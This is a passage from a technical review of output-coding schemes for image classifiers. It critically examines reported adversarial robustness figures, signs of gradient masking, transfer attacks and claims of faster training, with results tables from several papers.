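| 32-bit Hadamard, tanh | 4 | 2.63 | 57.4% | 89.8% |
| 64-bit Hadamard, tanh | 4 | 3.26 | 60.1% | not tested |
| Adversarially trained baseline (one-hot, softmax) | 1 | 45.90 | 47.0% | 92.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the code did little by itself. A single network with a 16-bit code kept 9.9% accuracy, about 3 points more than the same network with softmax. The logistic decoder with one-hot targets did slightly worse than softmax, and splitting the one-hot outputs between two networks gave 10.0%. Accuracy rose sharply only when Verma and Swami combined the code with the ensemble.

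On MNIST, a single network with the logistic decoder had an accuracy of 9.3%. Adding the code raised this to 42.1%, and dividing the one-hot outputs instead raised it to 38.2%. Verma and Swami describe the CIFAR-10 results as "all qualitatively similar" to those on MNIST. That is fair for the ensembles, but not for the single network with a code, which gained 33 points over the logistic decoder on MNIST and only 4 on CIFAR-10.

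The cause of the increase from 10.0% to 51.5% on CIFAR-10 is also unclear. Between those two rows, the code and the activation function changed, the number of networks doubled, and the number of parameters nearly doubled. Four networks with repeated one-hot outputs would have been a useful control, since that code also has a large Hamming distance.

Ensembles of 6 and 16 ordinary softmax networks, which Philippon and Gagné tested later, kept only 0.5% and 0.4% under PGD at the same limit, so extra networks alone do not explain the jump. Philippon and Gagné also built a 16-bit coded ensemble in which groups of four bits share most of their layers, much as in Verma and Swami's design. It kept 8.4% under plain PGD, compared with the 51.5% in the table. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the codebook and the training. But Philippon and Gagné ran PGD for 200 steps and chose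 a decoder that avoids numerical problems, so much of the original figure probably came from a weak attack or a decoder prone to such problems.

Lengthening the code from 16 to 64 bits raised the CIFAR-10 result further, from 51.5% to 60.1%. The 64-bit ensemble also had 41% more parameters, so greater distance between codewords may not explain the whole gain. On MNIST, a 32-bit code did slightly worse than a 16-bit one. Verma and Swami expected diminishing returns once a code is long relative to the number of classes.

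### Results under other attacks

Verma and Swami tried three other attacks, starting with Carlini–Wagner. The blind-spot attack first multiplies every pixel value by a constant, here 0.8, and then runs Carlini–Wagner on the result. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA) was at or near the top of public rankings of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks in mid-2019. They also measured accuracy on images with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

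| Model | Clean images | Carlini–Wagner | Blind-spot | DAA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax | 86.4% | 8% | 4% | not tested | 81.5% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 8% | 10% | not tested | 83.2% |
| Two networks, one-hot | 87.7% | 24% | 14% | not tested | 85.2% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 76% | 76% | 51.4% | 84.2% |
| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 78% | 77% | 53.9% | 86.9% |
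| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 76% | 76% | 54.3% | 87.5% |
| Adversarially trained baseline | 87.1% | 8% | 0% | 44.7% | 85.6% |

The coded ensembles lost no accuracy on clean images, which is an advantage over adversarial training. The code made little difference on images with random noise, the kind of disturbance that coding theory describes, because even the softmax network classified 81.5% of them correctly. Verma and Swami also found that their classifiers often had low confidence in their predictions on adversarial images, which is a separate claim from robust accuracy.

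Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the 16-bit ensemble kept 76% accuracy and the baseline only 8%. The baseline's poor result is not very surprising, because Mądry and colleagues had trained that network against L-infinity perturbations and Carlini–Wagner minimises L2 distance. The 76% is harder to interpret. The attack has no built-in perturbation limit, and Philippon and Gagné explain that it yields a meaningful accuracy only if the tester sets a threshold and discards larger perturbations. Without a threshold, a working attack should always succeed, because a large enough change can turn any image into one from another class. Verma and Swami's main text gives no threshold. On MNIST, the attack failed on every image against the 16-bit and 32-bit ensembles and on 54% of images even against the undefended softmax network, so either the permitted perturbation was small or the attack was not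 working properly.

The sample may also have been small. All the Carlini–Wagner and blind-spot figures, on both datasets, are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test images. A result of 76% would then have a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to tell the three code lengths apart.

Verma and Swami added the CIFAR-10 and DAA results after their paper was peer reviewed. In the public reviews, two reviewers asked whether the method worked on CIFAR-10, and one of them also wanted stronger attacks. Both raised their scores after the new results were added. Another reviewer doubted the theory, objecting that the volume of the uncertain region in logit space is irrelevant unless one knows where real images fall, and that a repeated one-hot code increases the Hamming distance without any obvious benefit. The reviewer also noted that adversarial examples exist in problems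 with only two classes, where no interesting codes are available. With two classes, every useful column of the codebook separates the same two groups, so a longer codeword can only repeat the same decision or its opposite. This is a strong objection to treating one-hot encoding as the main cause of adversarial examples, though it doesn't rule out that codes could help when there are more classes.

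### The case against gradient masking

Verma and Swami argued that their defence, unlike most that had seemed to resist white-box attacks, did not mask gradients. Their main evidence was a graph of accuracy against the PGD perturbation limit, based on 200 randomly chosen test images. On both datasets, accuracy fell towards zero as the limit grew. On MNIST it dropped sharply around 0.5, where an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey. They called this "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. The coded ensembles also remained much more accurate than the adversarially trained network at limits larger than the one it had trained on. Verma and Swami took this as a sign that the ensembles' robustness was not tied to a particular perturbation size.

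However, a falling curve shows only that the attack eventually works, not that it finds the adversarial images that exist at 0.031. The grey image provides a stricter test. A perturbation of 0.5 can turn any digit into the same grey square, which the classifier has to give a single label, so its true robust accuracy at 0.5 can't be higher than the share of the most common MNIST digit, about 11%. The reported accuracy was still nearly 40%, so PGD must have missed an adversarial image for roughly a quarter of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues therefore read the graph as evidence of gradient masking.

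Verma and Swami also argued that their networks used ordinary convolutional and dense layers and changed only the output encoding. But an attack on the class probabilities also has to pass through the decoder that follows those layers. When the tanh outputs match the correct codeword exactly, their inner product with every other codeword in a Hadamard code is zero. If a small deviation makes all those inner products negative, the decoder replaces them with zero and gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. The loss is then flat, even with ordinary layers, and PGD has no gradient to follow, however close an adversarial image may be.

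Several tests that might have revealed the problem are missing from the tables. There is no FGSM result. Philippon and Gagné treat FGSM as an early warning, because a stronger attack should always leave lower accuracy. All the attacks were white-box, so there was no transfer attack to compare them with. The paper reports no attack on the raw logits before the tanh, and no PGD attack with a margin loss in place of cross-entropy. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* that the attacks were also untargeted. An attacker who targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn gets nine attempts per image, and random restarts multiply that number. The main text mentions no restarts and leaves the attack settings to a supplement, so its tables alone don't show how thorough the PGD attack was.

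## What is multi-way encoding, and what did it report?

In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) gave each class a long list of real numbers as its codeword, rather than a binary codeword like those Verma and Swami used. Verma and Swami had based their case on the distance between codewords, but Kim and colleagues argued that one-hot targets make the gradients of separately trained networks similar, so an attacker who has one network can fool another. In their tests on MNIST, the new codewords made transfer attacks much weaker. On CIFAR-10, they combined the codewords with adversarial training and reported 52.4% accuracy under a long PGD attack, compared with 44.9% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had released.

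### Random orthogonal codewords

The codebook contains one vector per class, all at right angles to one another. Kim and colleagues start from random vectors and apply Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which takes the vectors in turn and subtracts from each one its overlap with those before it. For the first two vectors, a_1 and a_2, the steps are

e_1 = a_1 / ‖a_1‖

u_2 = a_2 − (a_2 · e_1) e_1

e_2 = u_2 / ‖u_2‖

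The procedure subtracts from a third vector its overlap with both e_1 and e_2, and treats later vectors the same way. For example, if a_1 = (1, 2, 2) and a_2 = (3, 0, 0), then e_1 is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and the overlap a_2 · e_1 is 1. Subtracting 1 × e_1 from a_2 leaves u_2 = (2.67, −0.67, −0.67), which is orthogonal to e_1. Dividing u_2 by its norm gives e_2 = (0.94, −0.24, −0.24).

The codeword for class k is β e_k, where β is a scaling factor that depends on the length of the code. For MNIST's ten classes, the codewords have 2,000 entries and β is 1,000, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 22. The distance between any two codewords is √2 times their norm, as it is for one-hot vectors and Hadamard codewords.

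The final layer has 2,000 outputs and no softmax. Training minimises the mean squared error between the output g and the correct codeword c,

L = (1/N) · [ (g_1 − c_1)² + … + (g_N − c_N)² ]

and the decoder picks the nearest codeword. The extra dimensions don't allow any decision rule that ten logits couldn't express, so a real benefit would have to come from what training does to the earlier layers.

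Saito and Roy had used a closely related method in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*. They drew 128 random numbers between −1 and 1 for each class and trained a network with tanh outputs to match them by minimising the squared error. Other earlier work had used output codes to make training converge faster, but Kim and colleagues aimed for robustness.

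### Gradients with fixed signs

With softmax and one-hot targets, the slope of the loss at each logit is the probability minus the target. This is always negative for the correct class and positive for all the others, so the slopes of two networks can differ in size but not in sign. With squared error, the signs can differ too, because the slope at output i is 2(g_i − c_i)/N, which is positive if the output g_i is above its target c_i and negative if it is below.

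The table compares pairs of networks that all classify a cat photograph correctly. The multi-way codeword for "cat" is (1, 2, 2), which is e_1 with β = 3.

| Network | Output | Slopes of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, first network | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | −0.34, +0.24, +0.10 |
| One-hot, second network | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.60, +0.35, +0.25 |
| Multi-way, first network | 0.7, 2.3, 1.7 | −0.2, +0.2, −0.2 |
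| Multi-way, second network | 1.3, 2.6, 1.7 | +0.2, +0.4, −0.2 |

An attacker multiplies these slopes by the network's transposed Jacobian to get the gradient for the pixels. All one-hot networks therefore start this calculation with the same signs for a given class. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes their pixel gradients similar too, which helps adversarial images transfer between them. A one-hot code with N outputs allows N sign patterns, one per class, whereas N real-valued outputs allow 2^N. Kim and colleagues add that only a small fraction of these patterns would push an image towards a wrong class.

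This counting argument makes sense for a transfer attack, because the attacker can't be sure that a gradient from the substitute model will also harm the target. It has little bearing on a white-box attack, where the attacker computes the target's own gradient and needs only one harmful direction, however many harmless ones there are.

An attacker who knows the codebook can also restore a fixed direction at the output by choosing a different loss. Let c be the correct codeword and c′ a wrong one. Because the two have equal norms, the difference between the squared distances is

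‖g − c′‖² − ‖g − c‖² = 2 g · (c − c′)

The attacker tries to make this difference negative. The difference has gradient 2(c − c′) with respect to g, which doesn't depend on the network's output, so it is the same for every network with the same codebook. The difference is another form of the margin loss, and Kim and colleagues used a version of it, with the nearest wrong codeword as c′, in their attacks on adversarially trained networks.

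The squared error is less useful to an attacker. Its gradient points away from the correct codeword along whatever small deviation the output already has, rather than towards another codeword. Only ten of the 2,000 output dimensions affect the decision. If the deviation pointed in a random direction, on average 0.5% of its squared length would lie in those ten dimensions, and an attack that tried to increase the deviation would mostly change the output in ways that can't alter the label. Training shrinks the output in the irrelevant dimensions, but whatever remains there can still misdirect the attack.

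Saito and Roy's results show signs of this problem. On their coded CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 0.1, they measured 60.4% accuracy under FGSM and 83.9% under PGD. FGSM takes only a single step but lowered accuracy more, so PGD on the squared error was clearly failing. Their distance-based version of the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 36.8% to 85.9%.

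### Do the gradients really differ?

Kim and colleagues trained two small convolutional architectures, A and C, on MNIST with each encoding and without adversarial training. All the networks had about 99% accuracy on clean images. The researchers then took pairs of networks with architecture A and computed the correlation between the signs of their gradients at the pixels and at two intermediate layers.

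| Gradient measured at | Two one-hot networks | Two multi-way networks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Pixels | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

As predicted, multi-way networks are much less alike than one-hot networks, but it is less certain that the final layer is responsible. The similarity between one-hot networks grows from 0.24 to 0.35 on the way back to the pixels, whereas one might expect it to fade if it originated in the final layer. The figures for intermediate layers are only rough, because Kim and colleagues averaged the gradients over each layer's channels to make separate networks comparable.

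The transfer results follow the same pattern. Each entry below is the accuracy of the row's network on FGSM images made using the column's network, with a limit of 0.2. Bold entries are for white-box attacks.

| Target | One-hot A | Multi-way A | One-hot C | Multi-way C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot A | **34.9%** | 93.6% | 56.8% | 95.5% |
| Multi-way A | 88.7% | **54.9%** | 92.5% | 82.9% |
| One-hot C | 30.1% | 83.6% | **22.5%** | 93.3% |
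| Multi-way C | 94.3% | 87.5% | 96.1% | **70.5%** |

A sensible attacker would use whichever substitute model works best. Against architecture C, the best substitute reduces accuracy to 30.1% with one-hot encoding and 87.5% with multi-way encoding. Against architecture A, the figures are 56.8% and 82.9%. In both multi-way cases, the best substitute uses the same encoding as the target model. Multi-way encoding therefore greatly improves transfer robustness even if the attacker knows the code, at least under a single-step attack.

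### Is it the signs or the number of outputs?

Kim and colleagues also varied the length of the codewords and tested each version with FGSM at the same limit.

| Outputs | Transfer attack | White-box attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.4% | 18.1% | 96.8% |
| 20 | 52.4% | 23.5% | 97.0% |
| 40 | 62.4% | 27.4% | 97.9% |
| 80 | 71.3% | 38.8% | 98.3% |
| 200 | 73.7% | 40.3% | 98.5% |
| 500 | 78.0% | 39.5% | 98.8% |
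| 1,000 | 79.6% | 45.8% | 98.8% |
| 2,000 | 83.6% | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| 3,000 | 82.9% | 45.3% | 98.9% |

The white-box result for 2,000 outputs matches that of multi-way network A in the transfer table, so the sweep probably used that architecture. If so, the ten-output version did worse in the white-box test than its one-hot counterpart (18.1% against 34.9%). Ten real-valued outputs already allow 1,024 sign patterns, so letting outputs take either sign was evidently not enough to improve white-box robustness.

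Longer codes generally did better, but white-box accuracy fell by almost 10 points between 2,000 and 3,000 outputs, which suggests that individual results vary a lot. Kim and colleagues chose 2,000 outputs because of this sweep, so the 54.9% may be partly due to chance. The scale β also depends on code length, so the sweep may have varied both. Saito and Roy found no significant difference between codewords of 64, 256 and 1,024 entries. Longer codes could also have raised white-box accuracy partly by weakening the attack. FGSM, as Kim and colleagues define it, uses the gradient of the training loss, and the squared error becomes less useful for directing the attack as the number of irrelevant dimensions grows.

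An ablation in the appendix separates the effect of the loss from that of the codewords. The attacker again uses FGSM on a one-hot network with the other architecture. The numbers in brackets are the correlations between the two networks' pixel gradients.

| Training of the target | Outputs | Target A, substitute C | Target C, substitute A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 10 | 56.8% (0.25) | 30.1% (0.25) |
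| One-hot, squared error | 10 | 55.9% (0.09) | 42.1% (0.13) |
| Random orthogonal, softmax | 10 | 67.4% (0.08) | 53.7% (0.10) |
| Random orthogonal, squared error | 2,000 | 92.5% (0.02) | 94.3% (0.03) |

One-hot targets with the squared error do not fix the signs of the slopes, and the correlation did fall by about half or more, but accuracy hardly changed for target A and rose by only 12 points for target C. Random codewords with softmax did better, although softmax still fixes the signs of the slopes at the ten class scores. This is the opposite of the order that the sign argument predicts. Most of the gain came with the 2,000 outputs, and the ablation has no other network of that width, such as one that repeats each one-hot entry 200 times.

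In a related study, *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks to output a spectrogram of a voice speaking the class name, represented as a 64 by 64 grid of numbers for CIFAR images. They reported more robust features with these labels, and also with shuffled spectrograms and images of random Gaussian blobs. Grids with the same value in every entry did not have this benefit, so having many outputs is not enough by itself. These constant grids all lie on a single line in the output space, which leaves much less room between classes. Chen and colleagues attacked their networks only with FGSM and a five-step version of it, both of which used the gradient of the training loss.

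Accuracy under FGSM can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025), a network learns its own codebook for CIFAR-10, and one of the paper's models kept 40.77% accuracy under FGSM but 3.21% under PGD. The MNIST tables include no PGD results for multi-way networks without adversarial training.

### Removing a watermark

If multi-way encoding makes networks less alike, a thief could use it to disguise a stolen network. Another group had proposed a watermark for networks, in which the owner adds a mark to some training images and trains the network to misclassify them in a particular way. A copy of the network will make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues regarded the marked images as adversarial examples that transfer from the original to the copy, and tried to stop the transfer.

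Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked CIFAR-10 network on half of the test set and evaluated it on the other half. Before fine-tuning, the stolen network gave the planted answer on 98.6% of marked images. Fine-tuning with a new one-hot output layer reduced this to 87.8%, while fine-tuning with a multi-way layer reduced it to 12.9%, close to the 10.0% of a multi-way network trained from scratch. With the multi-way layer, accuracy on ordinary images was 80.2% instead of 85.6%. They mention freezing the convolutional layers only for the multi-way version, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference.

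### Combining the code with adversarial training

None of the networks described so far used adversarial training. For their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues added adversarial training and attacked both the resulting network and the one Mądry and colleagues had released, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

| Test | Mądry and colleagues | Multi-way |
|---|---|---|
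| Clean images | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| Transfer from a copy of the baseline | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| Transfer from a multi-way copy | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| White-box PGD, 1,000 steps | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| White-box PGD, 5,000 steps, 50 restarts | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| Gradient-free attack | 46.6% | 56.9% |

The multi-way network's large advantage against transfer attacks has almost disappeared. Images from a copy of the one-hot baseline are the most effective against both networks, and the multi-way network resists them only 2.7 points better than the baseline does. It does slightly worse than the baseline against images from a multi-way copy. Those images were also less effective than one would expect from the gradient argument. The attacker knew the codebook and used the margin loss, so turning one class into another required the same change at the output layer of both multi-way networks, yet the images transferred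 less well than those from the baseline copy. The final layer doesn't seem to determine how well an attack transfers between adversarially trained networks.

Accuracy also depended on the attacker's confidence setting, κ, in the margin loss. At κ = 10, the multi-way network correctly classified 83.0% of the adversarial images generated from the multi-way copy. Accuracy fell to 72.2% at κ = 1,500 and stayed there for larger values.

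The white-box advantage is larger, at 7.5 points under the strongest PGD attack. It is also less expected, because the gradient argument is about transferred attacks.

### Does the encoding explain the white-box gain?

The baseline was a network that someone else had already trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. Kim and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images. The clean images probably help to explain the multi-way network's higher clean accuracy. They may also explain why it was more accurate on images with each of ten common kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. Its average lead on those images was 1.9 points, no larger than its lead on clean images. The mixture is a less likely explanation for the gain under PGD, because training on clean images usually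 makes a network somewhat less robust.

Other details of training could easily account for 7.5 points. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran AutoAttack on many published CIFAR-10 networks at the same limit. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy. Two other adversarially trained networks, both with ordinary one-hot targets, kept 49.25% and 53.42%. The developers of the 49.25% network had reported 53.29% in their own tests, which is about what the multi-way network scored under 1,000-step PGD.

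A better control would be a one-hot network with the same architecture, mixture of images and training schedule. Kim and colleagues came closer to this on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by training the baselines themselves. Their graphs show that the multi-way networks were more accurate than the baselines under both white-box and transfer attacks, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 7 points higher. But the baselines still used softmax and cross-entropy, so they differed from the multi-way networks in the codewords, the loss and the width of the final layer.

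### Were the attacks strong enough?

Kim and colleagues tested for gradient masking more thoroughly than Verma and Swami. Accuracy eventually stopped falling as they added PGD steps, iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks beat transfer attacks. Random restarts reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, and an attack with no perturbation limit succeeded on every image. Their attack was nearly as strong as AutoAttack on the baseline, reducing accuracy to 44.9% compared with 44.04% for AutoAttack.

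The result of one of the paper's own checks looks odd, though. As the perturbation limit grew from 2/255 to 6/255, the multi-way network's accuracy dropped from 78.9% to 55.8%. Between 6/255 and 14/255, a range twice as wide, it lost only another 7.7 points. Then it fell from 48.1% to 29.7% between 14/255 and 18/255. It's hard to see why a network trained for a limit of 8/255 would lose so little accuracy as the limit rises to 14/255 and then so much just beyond it. PGD may have missed adversarial images in the middle of that range, perhaps because its step size didn't suit the larger limits.

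To explain the white-box gain, Kim and colleagues plotted how the networks respond as an image moves along the gradient direction. The baseline's curves were nearly straight, while the multi-way network's were curved for images it classified correctly. They argued that this non-linearity protects against gradient-based attacks. But the plots show the correct logit for the baseline and the squared error for the multi-way network. Squared error traces a parabola even when the output changes linearly, so some of the curvature comes from the choice of what to plot. If the surface does bend in ways that mislead gradient-based attacks, that would be a reason to suspect gradient masking.

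The gradient-free result, 56.9%, is only partly reassuring. One defence that Croce and Hein tested had a reported accuracy of 58.6%. Its accuracy was 64.22% under AutoAttack's gradient-free random search, but 29.35% under AutoAttack's four attacks together. A gradient-free attack that does worse than PGD therefore doesn't prove that PGD has found most of the adversarial images.

Multi-way encoding isn't among the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results. Testing it with AutoAttack would be fairly simple, since the ten inner products between the output and the codewords can serve as logits. Kim and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2020, and their code is public, but nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation with AutoAttack or any other attack, so the only evidence for the white-box gain comes from their own tests.

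## Do alternative output codes speed up training?

Kim and colleagues wanted robustness, but they credit two earlier papers with using output codes for "increased performance and faster convergence". That phrase combines separate claims. A network may reach a given accuracy in fewer epochs (passes through the training set), need less computation in total, or end up more accurate however long it trains. A code that halves the number of epochs but requires 16 networks needs eight times as much computation for training. If a code raises a network's final accuracy, the network will often reach any given accuracy earlier, even if it takes just as long to level off.

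Only one of the two papers compared convergence with one-hot encoding.

### Higher accuracy with long codes

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Representation Learning with Target Coding*, trained convolutional networks to output Hadamard codewords of 63, 127 or 255 bits by minimising the squared error. The baselines were one-hot softmax networks with the same architecture. Compared with these, the 255-bit codes raised accuracy from 79.3% to 85.5% on rotated MNIST digits with distracting backgrounds, from 69.8% to 73.2% on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), and from 61.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100. The coded networks had an extra stage of fine-tuning with a logistic regression layer, but most of the gain remained when the decoder picked the nearest codeword instead. Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the last two convolutional layers on MNIST, and one-hot encoding did worse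 at every size.

Yang and colleagues' convergence graphs compare Hadamard codes only with one another. Codes of all three lengths reached their best accuracy in almost the same number of iterations. Yang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each code, found no significant difference in final performance, and used the same settings throughout. They remarked that the learning rate mainly affects convergence speed, so these settings suit a comparison of accuracy better than one of speed.

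Yang and colleagues found that the code made training harder on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, so they split the codewords into ten segments and fine-tuned a pre-trained network separately for each. The accuracy of AlexNet, a standard network of the time, rose from 56.9% to 58.4% with 1,023-bit codewords and to 58.9% with 2,047-bit codewords. This result compares ten fine-tuned networks with one, and averaging ten one-hot networks might have improved accuracy as much.

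### Faster convergence with short codes

The speed claim comes mainly from Rodríguez, Bautista and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond One-hot Encoding*. Their codes are usually shorter than one-hot vectors, whereas the codes proposed as defences are longer. One of their recipes uses about 10 log₂ n outputs for n classes, which gives 66 outputs for 100 classes and 100 for 1,000. The network's output z goes through a decoder that gives class i the score

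D_i = −½ ‖ C_i − z/‖z‖ ‖²

and softmax with cross-entropy then works on these scores. Training therefore aims directly at the correct class instead of treating each entry of the codeword as a separate task.

For ImageNet and Places-205, a set of scene photographs, they took an AlexNet already trained on the same dataset, reset its last two layers to random weights and retrained it. The learning rate was 0.001, or 0.01 for the reset layers, and they mention no separate tuning for each code. Validation accuracy rose faster with random Gaussian codewords than with one-hot targets, most clearly when each training step used a small mini-batch of images. With larger mini-batches, the final accuracy was about the same. They present these results as curves and don't convert them into epochs or hours saved. The curves also show how quickly new output layers learn from features that already work, which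 is easier than training a network from scratch.

Rodríguez and colleagues did train a small network from scratch on CIFAR-100, for 100 epochs with each code. These are the final accuracies:

| Code | 66 outputs | 99 or 100 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 32.4% | 49.2% | – |
| Dense random | 43.9% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| Gaussian, real-valued | 44.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Gaussian, rounded to bits | 45.0% | 47.1% | 49.1% |
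| Data-based, real-valued | 48.0% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Data-based, rounded to bits | 46.7% | 49.0% | 48.9% |

With 100 outputs, real-valued Gaussian codewords, the kind used for the ImageNet curves, were more than 4 points less accurate than one-hot encoding. Only the data-based codes beat one-hot encoding, by less than a point and without error bars. A one-hot code with 66 outputs leaves out 34 of the 100 classes, which probably explains the result that the paper presents as a sign that one-hot encoding is fragile. Getting 49.2% right on the remaining 66 classes would give 32.5% overall, almost exactly the reported figure.

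The data-based codes start from a matrix of similarities between classes. Each eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix derived from those similarities, splits the classes into two groups while separating as few similar classes as possible. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the first entry of the code correlated at 0.79 with having a perching-bird shape. The code also matched one-hot encoding on this dataset with a quarter as many outputs, and did far better with mini-batches of only 16 images. Rodríguez and colleagues computed the similarities from a pre-trained network's features, so part of the advantage may come from information that the one-hot targets lacked.

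### Denser signals or larger steps?

Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to the sparse gradients of one-hot training. At the start, softmax gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. The loss gradient for an image is then about −0.999 on its own class's logit, which pushes that logit up, and 0.001 on each of the others, which pushes them down. A given class has a 23% chance of appearing in a random mini-batch of 256 images, and a 1.6% chance in a mini-batch of 16. Most logits therefore get a strong upward push only occasionally, whereas with a dense code every image gives most outputs a substantial error.

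This fits the finding that codes helped most with small mini-batches. It also suggests the benefit should mostly disappear on CIFAR-10, where the defences were tested, because a mini-batch of 100 images contains about ten from each class.

But a code also changes the size of the training steps. With inner-product decoding, a coded layer with weights W acts like an ordinary one with weights V = CW. If h holds the features, p the class probabilities, y the one-hot target and η the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes V by

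ΔV = −η C Cᵀ (p − y) hᵀ

An ordinary softmax layer has the same formula without CCᵀ. For a Hadamard code with N bits, CCᵀ is N times the identity matrix, so a 64-bit code trains the final layer exactly as one-hot encoding would with a learning rate 64 times higher. The gradient passed back to the features is unchanged. If accuracy rises faster with the code, the reason may be a better learning rate, which could also be used with one-hot encoding.

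The normalisation in Rodríguez and colleagues' decoder complicates the formula by dividing the gradient by ‖z‖ and removing its component along z, but the size of the codewords still affects the step. For Gaussian codewords with 100 entries, the diagonal values of CCᵀ are about 100. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each code and compare the best curves.

When the off-diagonal entries of CCᵀ are nonzero, an update that raises one class's score also changes the scores of other classes, which adjusting the learning rate can't do. If two bird species have 8-bit codewords that agree in six positions, their inner product is 4, compared with 8 for a codeword with itself. The part of the update that raises one species' score then raises the other's by half as much. An image of one bird therefore helps the network learn features common to both, which is useful when there are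 few images per class, but it does less to tell the two apart. Different Hadamard codewords have an inner product of zero, so they don't share updates in this way. In *Improving Deep Representation Learning via Auxiliary Learnable Target Coding*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticise both one-hot and Hadamard codes for modelling relations between classes poorly or inflexibly, and instead learn the codewords during training.

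Chollet (2016), in *Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification*, had already used relations between classes to argue for dense targets. For images with several labels each, out of many thousands, he reported faster and more accurate training than with a sigmoid cross-entropy loss, which treats every class as an independent yes-or-no question. This baseline differs from the softmax that the defences replace.

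### Larger labels, longer training

Chen and colleagues, who used spectrograms and other grids of numbers as labels, also proposed that such labels give a stronger error signal. But they trained networks on these labels for 600 epochs, compared with 200 for one-hot labels. In both cases, they started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten halfway through training and again three-quarters of the way through. Final accuracy was similar in most cases. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, the deepest of their three networks, scored 93.2% with one-hot labels and 92.7% with spectrograms. The gap was larger for the smaller ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, which scored 68.1% with one-hot labels and 64.7% with spectrograms.

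They also report that feature clusters form earlier in training with spectrograms. But their plots compare the networks at equal percentages of training, and 10% is epoch 60 for the spectrogram network and epoch 20 for the one-hot network.

The difference in training length also affects their result on data efficiency. When Chen and colleagues trained on 1% to 20% of CIFAR-10, the larger labels gave higher accuracy with two of the three networks and similar accuracy with ResNet-32. They kept the training settings from the full dataset, so with 1% of the data (450 images) and mini-batches of 128, the one-hot network gets about 800 weight updates and the spectrogram network about 2,400. The one-hot networks may simply have needed more training. Extra epochs can't be the whole explanation, since grids with the same value in every entry did worse than the other large labels, but a one-hot run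 of 600 epochs would have been an easy control.

### Fixed simplex classifiers

A fixed codebook is equivalent to a fixed last layer, because the decoder multiplies the network's output by a matrix that training never changes. Recent work on fixed last layers often uses a simplex, the most evenly spread set of codewords. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fixing the last layer reduces accuracy only slightly. It also cites a proposal to steer the layer towards the nearest simplex during training, which is meant to converge better than fixing a simplex from the start.

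*Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) cites a related result about neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class gather around one point and these points form a simplex. Training reportedly reached this state faster with the last layer's weights constrained to be orthogonal than with a fixed simplex. Faster collapse doesn't necessarily mean reaching a given accuracy sooner, and the comparison was with another fixed code rather than a freely trained one-hot layer.

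Alternative output codes cannot reduce the number of training epochs for classifiers whose final weights come from a formula, because calculating those weights takes no epochs. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) confirms that simplex targets leave these classifiers' predictions unchanged.

### What a code costs

Shorter codes shrink the output layer, but in most image classifiers that layer accounts for only a small part of the computation. AlexNet's last layer multiplies 4,096 features by 1,000 columns of weights, which takes about 4.1 million multiplications per image. A code with 100 outputs needs about 0.5 million, including the comparison with 1,000 codewords. This saves about 0.5% of the network's roughly 700 million multiplications. The output layer matters more in segmentation, where a network labels every point of an image. However, *Beyond one-hot encoding?*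 (2025) reports that simple nearest-codeword decoding takes a lot of computation there and uses no less memory than one-hot encoding.

Defences that give each bit its own network are far more expensive. Philippon and Gagné built binary classifiers from nine convolutional layers followed by a small head with two more convolutional layers and one output. If K bits share each set of nine layers, an N-bit code costs

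(N/K) · F + N · H

where F is the cost of the nine layers and H that of one head. From the published layer sizes for CIFAR-10, F comes to 64.1 million multiplications per image and H to 0.2 million. The cost is therefore almost proportional to N/K, the number of separate feature extractors. The last column below multiplies this cost by the number of epochs, with the single softmax network set to 1.

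| Model | Feature extractors | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 1 | 0.5 | 400 | 1 |
| 16 softmax networks | 16 | 8.2 | 400 | 16 |
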